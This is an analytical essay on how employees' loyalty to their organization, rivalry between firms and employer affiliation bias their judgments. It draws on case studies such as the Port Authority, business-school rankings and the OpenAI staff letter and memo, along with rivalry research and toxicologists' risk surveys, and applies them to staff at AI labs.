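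If identification and perceived prestige were unrelated, but mood accounted for 20 percent of the variation in people's answers about each, the answers would have a correlation of 0.20 because the same mood would raise or lower both. A larger correlation, such as the average of 0.41 between identification and desirable attitudes, could be partly genuine but might overstate the real connection.

Asking the questions weeks apart, as Irshad and Bashir did, reduces the influence of a passing mood. It does less about stable habits, since someone who tends to agree with every statement will probably do so each time. Another solution is to ask someone else about employees' conduct. In *Does a Good Company Reduce the Unhealthy Behavior of Its Members?*, supervisors rated it. *The Role of Perceived External Prestige in Predicting Customer‐Oriented Citizenship Behaviors* used both supervisors' ratings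 and self-reports from employees of South Korean luxury hotels, and found that perceived prestige predicted how far employees went to help customers.

Supervisors' reports are less useful for measuring unethical behavior on the company's behalf. A supervisor may never learn that an employee misled a regulator, or may have approved of it. Employees may not admit to such behavior, and some surveys ask only whether they would be willing to engage in it. Employees who identify strongly with the company may also be less candid, since an admission would reflect badly on it, and the surveys would then understate the link between identification and misconduct.

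The people who return a questionnaire may also differ from those who don't. In the customer service organization that Smidts and his colleagues studied, 52 percent responded. The rate was 64 percent among managers and staff specialists, who identified more strongly with the organization, and 47 percent among operating and front-line employees. At an AI lab, a disillusioned researcher might ignore a survey about loyalty, especially if the lab had sent it.

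Few of these surveys included research laboratories. Most participants worked in banks, hotels, customer service and similar businesses, where wrongdoing is usually easier to recognize than in AI research. A bank clerk who lies about a fee knows the claim is false, but a researcher who calls a dangerous model safe may sincerely believe it, because the evidence is ambiguous and experts disagree about it. Questionnaires about deliberate misconduct would miss this kind of error, even if attachment to the lab had caused it.

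A better study would survey new employees of several labs before they started work and again every six months, and would keep contacting those who left. It would use the circles to measure identification, so that answers about criticism couldn't raise the score. An outside institution would need to hold the answers, since few people will admit to slanting a safety report if their manager might see what they said.

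## Case studies of organizations whose reputation was attacked

A case study of an organization under attack by outsiders can show how members' opinions and behavior change during the attack, whereas a survey records what employees feel on the day they answer it. Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich published one of the best-known case studies in 1991, about the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs airports, bridges, tunnels and a large bus terminal in Manhattan.

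### Homeless people at the Port Authority

Dutton and Dukerich interviewed managers and other employees about how they saw the organization. According to Oklahoma State University's textbook on organizational communication, staff most often described it as technically expert, ethical and able to fix anything. They also said it was not a social services agency.

In 1982 more homeless people began to gather in the Port Authority's bus terminal because many cheap single-room hotels had closed. The Port Authority, which had just renovated the building, treated them as a police matter and used an anti-loitering law to evict them. By 1985 homeless people were also in its airports and the World Trade Center, and managers had to budget for the problem. The bus terminal's managers now looked for social services agencies that would take people in, but their main aim was still to get homeless people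 out of the building.

In 1987, New York City repealed the anti-loitering law, and crack cocaine increased the number of homeless people. That year, the police union, in a contract dispute, spread damaging stories about the Port Authority in the press, and the public began to worry that the agency was treating homeless people inhumanely. The Port Authority then set up a central team and paid for research. In 1988 it funded the construction of two drop-in centers. When city officials balked at running them, Port Authority staff resigned themselves to doing the work and began to feel heroic about it. By 1989 they saw the organization as a "quiet advocate" for the homeless.

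The staff's idea of the Port Authority seems to have delayed action at first. As long as they thought social services were somebody else's job, evicting people fit with running a good bus terminal. The bad press then gave them a reason to act by threatening their belief that they were ethical, which was also part of their self-image.

But the police had also lost the law they relied on, just as the number of homeless people was rising. Even an organization that didn't care about its reputation would have needed a new policy. The study can't separate these causes because they all occurred in the same year. Concern for the organization's image better explains why the staff came to take pride in work they had wanted to avoid.

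Employees of an AI lab could limit their responsibilities in a similar way. They might consider teenagers' dependence on a chatbot a matter for parents and schools until newspapers called the lab callous. The Port Authority's example is only partly encouraging, because five years passed between the first evictions and the bad press. It might have taken longer to address a harm that reporters never noticed.

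### Business schools and a magazine ranking

In 1992 the magazine *Business Week* ranked American business schools using surveys of recent graduates and corporate recruiters. Earlier rankings had mostly relied on reputation, such as what deans thought of a school's research. Some schools that had always considered themselves elite were ranked outside the top five or ten. Kimberly Elsbach and Roderick Kramer interviewed 43 people at eight schools in the top 20, including deans, professors, student editors and directors of public relations, and published the results in 1996.

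Emory University's *Finding the right pond; key to surviving identity threats* reports that a magazine's ranking of schools threatened members' beliefs about what their school was good at and where it stood among its competitors. Members responded by stressing qualities that the magazine hadn't measured, or by comparing their school with a smaller group in which it did better. An administrator at Berkeley complained that the magazine had used the wrong measures, and someone at Carnegie Mellon said it had missed how innovative the program was. Elsbach concluded that "anyone can be number one if you come up with the right niche."

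Earlier research on individuals had led her to expect that people would turn to another part of their lives, as a professor whose article is rejected may console himself that he is still a good swimmer. But people with a strong connection to their school defended the school instead.

Some of their complaints were correct. Surveys of graduates and recruiters measure little about research, so a professor who objected that the ranking ignored research had a valid objection. It would look more self-serving if he had happily accepted the earlier rankings, which measured little about teaching.

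*Strategic Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2014) found similar behavior in what business schools displayed on their websites. Schools that did poorly in the *U.S. News* rankings were more likely to display a certification from another company, the Princeton Review. This shows that schools advertised selectively, but not that their staff sincerely believed the advertising, since a marketing officer can choose the most flattering rating without believing it.

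Elsbach advised organizations to be good at several things, so that a threat to one wouldn't demoralize everyone. But if an AI lab's staff can always point to some test on which their lab leads, an outside rating that exposes a weakness may not bother them enough to fix it.

### Protecting an identity and changing it

Petriglieri (2011), in *Under Threat*, defined identity threat as an experience that a person sees as a sign of possible harm to an identity's value, its meanings or the person's ability to live it out. She divided people's responses into those that protect the existing identity and those that change it. The examples here apply her scheme to an employee whose lab is accused of neglecting safety.

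| Response | Type | What the employee might do |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation | Protects | Call the critic ignorant or malicious |
| Concealment | Protects | Stop telling strangers where she works |
| Positive distinctiveness | Protects | Point to the lab's published safety research |
| Meaning change | Changes | Decide that the lab is an ordinary technology company |
| Importance change | Changes | Think of herself mainly as a scientist |
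| Exit | Changes | Resign and stop seeing herself as part of the lab |

The business schools' members mostly relied on positive distinctiveness and, to a lesser extent, disparaged the magazine's methods. The Port Authority's staff first protected their idea of the organization, then changed it to include helping the homeless as part of its work.

Petriglieri's theory concerns individuals, and people don't always respond in one of these six ways. *Exploring the social identity threat response framework* collected accounts from 224 people and analyzed 84 of them in depth. It found initial support for the theory but added three responses: ignoring the threat, seeking assistance and taking constructive action. The scheme also can't show whether a response is justified. An employee who calls a critic ignorant is derogating the critic in Petriglieri's sense even if the critic is ignorant.

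### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman from the board. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow both men to Microsoft unless the directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive within days.

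The letter reads like the work of people who identified strongly with OpenAI. In the full text, printed by DailyAI, the signers begin by calling OpenAI the world's leading AI company and later refer to "the company we work for and cherish." They then tell the directors that they are not competent to oversee OpenAI. In Petriglieri's terms, this combines positive distinctiveness with derogation. The Guardian reported that employees also posted in large numbers that "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

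The OpenAI employees who signed the letter cherished the company but were threatening to leave it. If they identified with OpenAI, they apparently identified with their colleagues and leaders, who could move with them to Microsoft, rather than with the nonprofit that legally controlled the company. They also accused the board of saying that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." They treated this idea as obviously outrageous, although a nonprofit founded to benefit humanity could conceivably do so by closing its own company.

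We may not learn much about the people who signed the petition from its wording. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that she understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it. No second source confirms this, but even if employees wrote the whole petition, only a few of them would have drafted it.

The staff also had a financial reason to sign. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, the investors had not yet sent the money, and the sale was at risk if Altman didn't return. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* relays a Business Insider report in which current and former employees called the threat to leave a bluff. Microsoft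 had only verbally promised to match their pay, and one employee doubted that it would replace their lost equity. Another said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake.

Some employees in the same report felt pressure to sign the letter. According to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who didn't sign, also described such pressure. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter didn't call for an independent replacement, although it did ask for two independent lead directors. Even Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped fire Altman, signed after staff pressed him to change his mind.

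A calculation with invented numbers shows how much pressure could matter. Suppose 400 of the 770 employees would sign regardless of what anyone else did. Another 250 would sign once half of their colleagues had, and 97 more once 80 percent had. The first 400 are 52 percent of the staff, so the next 250 join them. That brings the total to 84 percent, so the last 97 sign too, for a total of 747. If only 380 people had been willing to sign at the start, the letter would have stalled at 380 signatures. It is therefore impossible to tell from a count of 747 how many employees wanted Altman back.

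An employee could also have signed the letter without feeling attached to the company, owning shares or fearing her colleagues. The signatories complained that the board had given no written evidence for its allegations. Someone who watched the directors fire the chief executive and then replace his interim successor two days later might reasonably have doubted the board's competence.

The letter is weak evidence that OpenAI's staff identified strongly with the company, because they had many other possible motives for signing. Comparing signers with non-signers could show whether signers owned more shares, had worked there longer or sat near other signers. But 97 percent of staff signed, which left only 23 people for comparison.

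The staff's anger about a proposed merger is somewhat better evidence of identification. During the same crisis, directors briefly spoke with Dario Amodei about combining OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership. A June 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express says that news of the idea infuriated many OpenAI employees and that they were still angry after Altman returned. By then the merger no longer threatened their shares or jobs, so money explains the lasting anger less well. But the report relies on three people's memories, and employees may have been angry at the directors for considering the plan in secret.

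### The OpenAI memo of April 2026

Anthropic's rapid growth later threatened OpenAI's standing. In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told employees in a memo that Anthropic's revenue figures were inflated. She estimated the excess at about $8 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Two people told Reuters that Dresser's internal messages aimed to reassure staff demoralized by Anthropic's growth.

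The dispute was over whether to count partners' shares of sales as revenue. If a customer paid $100 for Anthropic's services through Amazon, and Amazon received $25 of it, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue. OpenAI, which subtracts what it pays its partner Microsoft, would report $75 for a similar sale. Anthropic told Reuters that it followed established accounting practices and that Amazon and Google were only distribution channels. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* pointed out that private companies' methods are so opaque that the figures are easy to attack.

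Like the business school administrators, Dresser responded to an unwelcome comparison by disputing the measure. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo* quotes her as saying that Anthropic's accounting "makes revenue look bigger than it is." The Decoder reports that she also accused Anthropic of a "strategic mistake" in not securing enough computing power, which she said made its products less reliable. She added that OpenAI had recognized the need for computing power earlier, so her response combined derogation with positive distinctiveness. She may still have been right about both Anthropic's accounting and its computing power.

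The memo was probably not meant only to raise morale. OpenAI made the same accounting argument to investors while both companies were preparing to go public. Employees who owned shares also had a financial reason to be discouraged by a competitor's success. The memo shows what an executive thought would reassure the staff, but not whether it did.

In the memo to OpenAI staff, Dresser conceded that Anthropic's early focus on coding tools had given it a head start, but argued that so narrow a focus could become a liability. Reuters reported that OpenAI was meanwhile moving more resources into its own coding product and concentrating more on business customers, Anthropic's traditional market. An organization can defend its self-image to its staff while changing its plans to be more like the rival it criticizes. Outsiders who read only the memo would underestimate how much OpenAI had learned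 from Anthropic.

### Other labs and the trouble with counting cases

These episodes don't show that OpenAI's staff are more defensive than other labs' staff, because both documents became public, while a similar memo at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI might never have leaked. Anthropic's people have responded to threats in different ways. In March 2026 Amodei accused Altman of using Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to help OpenAI. But when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September with a public warning, two of its safety leaders conceded much of what he said about the danger of AI.

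Counting famous cases would be a misleading way to estimate how often members become defensive. Imagine that critics attack 200 organizations in a year, and that the members of 20 respond furiously while the other 180 stay calm. If reporters write about 10 of the furious responses and 5 of the calm ones, two-thirds of the known cases will involve fury, although it happened in only 10 percent of the organizations.

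To estimate how often members respond in a particular way, researchers have to choose the organizations before they know the responses. *A Model of the Effects of Reputational Rankings on Organizational Change* came closer to this by testing a prediction across American business schools. Its results supported the prediction that a school's response would depend on whether its top managers thought the ranking conflicted with their own view of the school.

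Case studies are better at showing how long a response lasts. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, wrote that the unity of November 2023 was a distant memory six months later. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about OpenAI's culture began before the crisis and hardened when three safety-focused directors were removed. The crisis united most of the staff behind Altman, but it also contributed to Kokotajlo's eventual departure, a response Petriglieri calls exit.

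## Rivalry and own-firm optimism in records of behavior

Researchers can use complete records, such as every game in a sports season or every trade in a company's internal betting market, instead of relying on famous cases. These records show what people did when a match or money was at stake. Some show how people treat an opponent they have a history with, and others show whether employees bet too heavily on their own company.

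### What turns a competitor into a rival

Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw (2010) argued in *The Psychology of Rivalry* that a company's concern about a competitor depends partly on their history, whereas economists often treat competitors as interchangeable except for the threat they pose to profits. They defined rivalry as a relationship that makes beating a particular opponent matter more than the prize alone would justify. It exists in a competitor's mind, so one side can feel a rivalry that the other doesn't.

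One study measured rivalry in American men's college basketball. Before the 2005–06 season, student sportswriters rated the other teams in their conference from 0 (not a rival) to 10 (fierce rival). The final sample was 362 writers at 71 universities. Players and coaches at 11 universities gave very similar ratings (r = 0.89).

About half of the variation in the ratings came from the particular pairing of teams. Oregon State, for example, gave the University of Oregon a 10, although it gave its opponents 5.5 on average and the University of Oregon received 5.25 on average. Another 26 percent of the variation arose because some teams, mostly the successful ones, attracted more rivalry from everybody, and less than 5 percent because some teams felt more rivalry toward everybody. The rest was disagreement among raters.

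Location predicted rivalry best. Rivalry was about 0.4 points lower for each additional 100 miles between two stadiums, and 2.4 points higher when the teams were in the same state. It was also stronger between teams with similar records and academic standing, and between teams that had played each other often or split their games evenly. The all-time record mattered more than the last three seasons. These results support Tajfel and Turner's expectation that people compete hardest with groups like their own, which Diehl's experiment with minimal groups had contradicted.

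Rivalry had only a small effect on play. In 563 games, a one-standard-deviation increase in rivalry was associated with 1.25 fewer points per 100 possessions, a drop of about 1 percent, and with 4.5 percent more blocked shots. Kilduff and his colleagues thought the teams were defending harder. Players were no less accurate at free throws, which nobody can defend, so nerves are a less likely explanation for the lower scores. College players already try hard in every game, so rivalry may affect behavior more in other settings.

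Neighboring teams also compete for the same fans and recruits, so they may have more to gain by beating each other, as Kilduff and colleagues acknowledged. This explains less well the effect of evenly split games, which predicted rivalry even after the researchers controlled for how similar the teams' overall records were.

### Cheating a rival

In *Whatever It Takes to Win* (2016), Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues asked whether people behave less ethically toward rivals than toward other competitors. They first studied 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top soccer league, treating teams from the same city as rivals. Referees give yellow cards for moderate offenses, such as dangerous tackles or pretending to be fouled, and red cards for serious ones.

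In the second study, Ohio State students could send a true or false message to a partner who was supposedly at the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, or at Berkeley or Virginia. If the partner believed a lie, the student would earn 80 cents instead of 40. In the third study, adults recruited online played a car dealer selling used equipment to a competing dealer, and could earn a bonus by misleading the buyer about another offer. Half read that the two dealers had been evenly matched for 20 years, and half that the other dealership was fairly new.

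| | Against a rival | Against another competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow cards per match | 6.03 | 4.25 |
| Red cards per match | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Students who lied | 50% | 12% |
| Dealers who misled the buyer | 56% | 33% |

The soccer result held after the researchers controlled for league position, crowd size, margin of victory and how readily the referee gave cards. Referees may still have been stricter in local derbies. The experiments avoid that problem. They also isolate rivalry better because the payment for lying was the same in both conditions. But after the researchers removed suspicious participants, the student result rested on 12 liars out of 24 compared with 5 out of 41. Dealers in the rivalry condition also read in their instructions that they felt "a good deal of rivalry," so some may have been playing the role they were given.

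The dealers facing a rival were only slightly more likely to state a false number (28 percent against 24). Most of the difference in deception came from vaguer claims, such as calling a modest offer very strong. If AI companies behave similarly, rivalry would be more likely to lead them to make a flattering comparison of two models' safety than to invent a test result.

In a fourth study, people recalled a real rival, an ordinary competitor or an acquaintance before a similar negotiation. The study linked the effect to self-worth and status: people felt that losing to a rival would reflect worse on them, so they focused on winning and became more willing to deceive. Kilduff later suggested that just reading a news article about a rival company might make people want to win at all costs, even if they aren't competing directly.

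### Employees' bets on their own company

In a prediction market, an employee who bets that her company will meet a deadline loses money if it doesn't, whereas she would lose nothing by just saying it will. A contract might pay one unit if a project finishes on time and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.60 implies a 60 percent chance. If contracts on good news sell for more on average than they pay out, the traders were too optimistic.

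Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials company. The markets' forecasts were fairly accurate overall and better than those of the companies' own experts. The main flaw was that Google's forecasts were too optimistic.

An earlier draft, by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), describes the Google markets in detail. Between 2005 and 2007, 1,465 employees made about 70,000 trades in an artificial currency, which Google converted into raffle tickets for prizes. Contracts on the best outcome for Google were overpriced by about 10 percentage points, and contracts on finishing projects by a deadline were overpriced by about 24. The estimates imply that when contract prices implied an even chance of a project finishing on time, the real chance was about one in four. Traders showed no clear optimism about demand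 for Google's products and were slightly too pessimistic about outside events that would help the company.

Inside information can't explain this optimism, because traders acting on it would have made money. People working on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on good news about it, but their trades didn't reliably make a profit. Experienced software engineers at headquarters, who presumably also knew a lot, were less optimistic and earned more.

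Optimism rose by 3 or 4 points after a 2 percent rise in Google's share price and then faded within days, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz attributed to the mood at the company. A wish to impress managers wouldn't explain that pattern, though it may have led some employees to bet on their own projects. The prizes came to only about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, and a person might willingly give that up to make a project look healthy.

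New employees were more optimistic than others, the opposite of what we would expect if optimism grew with attachment to the company. Many had come straight from university and may have mistaken ambitious targets for forecasts. The bias also faded over the two and a half years, as traders gained experience and the less successful ones dropped out. Overconfidence therefore looks easier to reduce than loyalty, though optimism about deadlines may have little to do with loyalty.

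The other two companies' markets are less informative. The materials company's markets showed almost no bias, but nearly all of them concerned outside events such as commodity prices. At Ford, employees overestimated how much focus groups would like some proposed car features. But they could express optimism only by buying, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz couldn't separate optimism from a preference for buying over selling.

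Google's traders found out every quarter whether they were right. The claim that one lab will handle advanced AI more responsibly than its competitors can't be checked on a schedule like that, so experience may do little to correct it. A lab could run prediction markets on smaller questions, such as whether it will finish a promised safety test before a release, and let its staff bet on competitors' promises too. Its managers might not welcome the results, since Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project.

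### Retirement savings in company stock

Employees who put their retirement savings into their employer's stock risk losing their job and their savings together. Lauren Cohen's *Loyalty-Based Portfolio Choice* (2009) looked for loyalty in this decision by comparing employees of single-business companies with employees of conglomerates, who can't invest in their own division without buying stock in the whole company. Employees of single-business companies put about 10 percentage points more of their contributions into company stock.

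A wish to spread risk would lead to the opposite result, because a conglomerate's stock is usually more diversified. But inside information could produce the gap, because an employee who knows her own division well knows most of what matters about a single-business company and only a fraction of it for a conglomerate.

Shlomo Benartzi's *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001) is a check on that explanation. Employees put about 40 percent of their discretionary contributions into company stock where it had done best over the previous ten years, compared with about 10 percent where it had done worst. The companies whose employees bought the most stock didn't do better afterwards, as they should have if employees had been acting on inside information. Benartzi argued that employees expected past returns to continue, which they could do without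 feeling any loyalty to the company.

At AI labs, the closest equivalent is an employee's decision to keep her shares when the company lets her sell. She might keep them because of loyalty, inside knowledge, taxes or a few years of very large gains. If the whole industry's value then rose, employees who had kept their shares out of loyalty would look well informed. It would be fairer to test whether employees of different labs correctly predicted which lab's value would rise most.

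### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic share the conditions that produced rivalry in basketball. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after a dispute over how responsibly OpenAI was developing AI. Both companies are based in San Francisco, sell similar products and expect valuations of around a trillion dollars or more. The Indian Express describes leading AI researchers as a small circle who mostly studied under the same mentors and recruit from one another's labs.

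OpenAI and Anthropic have also taken turns leading. According to a June 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, Anthropic spent about three years catching up after ChatGPT appeared. In late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models because OpenAI had succeeded with them. A year later, an update to Anthropic's coding tool put OpenAI on the defensive. If the basketball findings apply to AI labs, the two companies should feel more rivalry toward each other than either feels toward Meta.

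The same report describes how OpenAI came to release ChatGPT. The company had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 it heard rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told employees to get a competing product ready as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude early that year, but later said it had held the model back for safety research.

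In 2026 the two companies raced to list their shares. Many advisers expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on June 1 and OpenAI followed a week later. Executives at both companies pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans, and some banks had to separate their teams to prevent leaks. Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready in time, and three people told Reuters that he said to find a way or hire bankers and lawyers who could. In public he said he didn't want to rush. In September the two companies were still racing, according to Murgia, in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*

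### Rivalry or ordinary competition

All of this could have happened even if the companies' leaders had never met. The first popular chatbot stood to win millions of customers, as ChatGPT did. Altman would have had good reason to hurry even if the rumor had been about Google. The first AI lab to go public can influence how investors value the others, and an analyst told Reuters that Anthropic might want to list first to settle its accounting dispute with OpenAI on its own terms.

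Google's behavior also supports the commercial explanation. When the Trump administration cut ties with Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of AI, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Murgia notes that Google then signed one too, although it has no history with Anthropic comparable to OpenAI's.

Money explains some smaller incidents less completely. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman and Amodei stood next to each other and refused to join hands for a photograph when the other executives did, though this is weak evidence about how either man decides when to release a model. Murgia says employees of the two companies often criticize each other over small things on X, which earns most of them no money.

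Rivalry could affect those decisions even if money accounts for most of them. If launching a model a month early is worth $100 million to a company, and another month of safety testing would avoid $110 million in losses, an executive who considers only these amounts will wait. If he would also pay $20 million for the satisfaction of beating a particular opponent, he will launch. If the testing were worth $200 million, he would wait despite the rivalry. In *We Take More Risks When We Compete Against Rivals*, Kilduff, To and colleagues suggest that managers in fields such as technology could use rivalry to encourage risk-taking, which is worrying advice for a lab whose mistakes could hurt people outside it.

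To tell rivalry from ordinary competition, researchers need to compare opponents that threaten a lab equally but have different histories with it. They could record how quickly OpenAI responds to major releases from Anthropic and from Google, and how many customers it loses to each release. If OpenAI responded to Anthropic in 10 days and to Google in 30 after losing the same number of customers to both, the difference would be hard to explain by ordinary competition. The products would have to be similar, since a company can respond faster when it already has a matching one nearly finished. Researchers would need to make the same comparison for Anthropic's responses to OpenAI and Google.

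A change in the market would also test whether OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic comes from commercial competition or shared history. In basketball, old results mattered more to rivalry than recent ones. If Google pulled far ahead of both labs and OpenAI's staff still measured themselves mainly against Anthropic, shared history would be the likelier reason, since purely commercial competition would shift most of their attention to Google.

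## How employer and field predict scientists' judgments of risk

Google's employees bet too heavily on their own projects, but people who misjudge deadlines may not also misjudge danger. To learn whether people who work in an industry underestimate the harm it can do, researchers have asked scientists with different employers the same questions about risk. Most of these surveys are about chemicals and nuclear waste.

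### Toxicologists in three countries

Toxicologists often test a chemical on rats or mice and then have to judge whether it would harm people. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, asked American toxicologists whether they agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the question in Canada in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and reported British toxicologists' answers in 1996 (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*).

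| Agreed with the statement | Respondents | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 150 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 312 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

The gap between industry and university toxicologists was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The British groups were small, with about 116 respondents in industry and 82 at universities, and a rough calculation puts the true gap there anywhere from 23 points to 4 points in the opposite direction. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so chance could explain that gap too. But industry toxicologists agreed least in all three countries, which would happen only about one time in 27 if employers made no difference.

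In Britain, 52 percent of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37 percent of university toxicologists. But when the statement specified that the test had found cancer, agreement was 22 points lower in industry and 2 points higher at universities. In a shorter article also titled *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic described a similar pattern in the United States and called the difference between employers an "affiliation bias."

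Someone could hold both opinions consistently, even though this looks like a double standard in which people trust a test until it produces bad news. If 10 of 100 chemicals cause cancer in humans, a test might catch 9 of those 10 but also raise a false alarm about 27 of the 90 harmless ones. It would be right about 72 of the 100 chemicals, yet only 9 of its 36 alarms would be real. A toxicologist who knew this could call the test fairly reliable and still doubt any particular finding of cancer. In Britain, 86 percent of toxicologists thought that animal studies overestimate cancer risk because some effects occur only at high doses. Government toxicologists, who have no commercial interest in chemicals, were also 15 percentage points less likely to agree once the statement mentioned cancer.

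For *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998) gave a similar survey to 19 senior managers of a large British chemical company. The managers considered most chemical risks quite small, and smaller than British toxicologists as a whole did. Their views were close to those of toxicologists in industry and government but unlike those of toxicologists at universities. Nineteen managers from one company can't represent an industry, and loyalty to a chemical company can't explain why government toxicologists held similar views.

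### Nuclear waste, radiation and nanotechnology

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and its waste. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues) appears to describe the same survey in more detail. The participants were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, which both have large federal nuclear facilities. They rated the risk of producing nuclear energy and of storing and transporting the waste from 1 (extreme risk) to 5 (no risk). The scientists' average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.2, or about "some risk." The general public's were between 2.1 and 2.3, closer to "a lot of risk."

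The scientists also disagreed with one another. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organizations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants.

Scientists at different employers may judge risk differently only because the employers hire from different fields. If a nuclear laboratory hires mostly physicists, its staff may worry less than a university's because physicists everywhere worry less. Barke and Jenkins-Smith still found a significant difference between types of employer after controlling for field. A similar survey of AI researchers would have to separate people who study safety from people who make models more capable, because labs and universities may employ them in different proportions.

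A later study compared two groups on opposite sides of the nuclear debate. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, surveyed 872 scientists and engineers at four U.S. national laboratories and 865 members of an activist network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has often criticized nuclear programs. All of them had a master's degree or a doctorate. They chose between three accounts of how small doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer:

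- **Threshold:** Doses below a certain level do almost no harm.
- **Linear:** The risk rises in proportion to the dose, however small the dose is.
- **Supralinear:** Small doses do more harm than their size would suggest.

Seventy percent of the laboratory scientists and 48 percent of the Union's members thought the threshold account was the most likely. In 2005 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence had strengthened the case for the linear account, though some uncertainty remained. By that standard, the laboratory scientists were more often too optimistic, but nearly half of the Union's members were too. Some or all of the respondents may have answered before the committee reported.

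Barke and colleagues also asked which account regulators should assume when they set safety standards. About half of each group (53 percent at the laboratories and 50 percent in the Union) chose a more cautious account than the one they believed. Less than 1 percent chose a less cautious one. The laboratory scientists thought radiation was less dangerous than the Union scientists did, but they were just as willing to recommend a margin of safety. A survey of AI labs should ask separately how dangerous people think AI is and how strict they think the rules should be, since their employer may influence one answer more than the other.

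The gap can be larger when business employees are surveyed, though few have been. In *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, 27 percent of academics agreed that nanotechnology posed a risk to health, compared with 21 percent of government respondents and 5 percent of business respondents (one person out of about 20). Even with so few business respondents, their margin of error doesn't overlap with that of academics. Among the general public, 66 percent agreed.

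### Four explanations for the gap

Identification, selection and inside knowledge could each explain why industry toxicologists doubt findings linking chemicals to cancer, just as they could explain a researcher's faith in her lab. Funding is another possible explanation, since money from chemical companies could influence a toxicologist even if she worked at a university and felt no loyalty to those companies.

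People answered these surveys only once, after they had chosen their jobs, so the results can't fully separate the four explanations. Slovic and colleagues acknowledged this limit in both the Canadian and the British results. In Canada, for example, industry toxicologists had tested more products and academics had done more research.

In Britain, women also made up a larger share of the toxicologists in universities (38 percent) than of those in industry (23 percent), and they gave higher ratings than men to 27 of the 29 hazards in the survey. This difference in the share of women can explain only a small part of the gap between employers. If women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call something risky, a 15-point difference in their share would produce a gap of only 3 points.

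Some of the British answers suggest that identification is not the whole explanation. University toxicologists were at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and in chemical pollution at work, as loyalty to an employer might predict. But the gap was at least as large for alcohol, suntanning and nuclear reactors, and loyalty to an employer would not obviously lead a toxicologist to play down the risk of suntanning. It seems more likely that people who worry less about risks in general are more willing to work in industry, or that working in industry makes people worry less about risks in general.

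There is a little evidence on how experience relates to judgments of risk. Slovic and colleagues showed the toxicologists results from real experiments in which male and female rats and mice had received an unnamed chemical, and asked how strongly each experiment suggested that the chemical caused cancer. British toxicologists with more years of experimental work saw slightly stronger evidence of cancer (r = −0.19 on a scale where low scores mean strong evidence). This is the opposite of what we would expect if working with such tests mainly taught people to dismiss alarming results. But the correlation is weak, and people may learn different lessons in a university laboratory than in a company.

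This exercise would be a good way to compare toxicologists with different employers, because everyone judged the same data and an expert panel had already assessed the chemical. If industry toxicologists saw less evidence than the panel did while academics agreed with it, private information about the chemical couldn't be the reason. But the panel could be wrong, and few people from any background agreed with it on all four experiments. Only 8 of the 312 British toxicologists did.

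To separate the effect of a scientist's employer from the effect of their funding, researchers need information about both. Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, examined where scientists worked, who paid for their research and which discipline they came from. With data like these, researchers can compare university scientists who have industry grants with those who don't. They can't tell from the data whether the scientists already held their opinions when they applied for the money.

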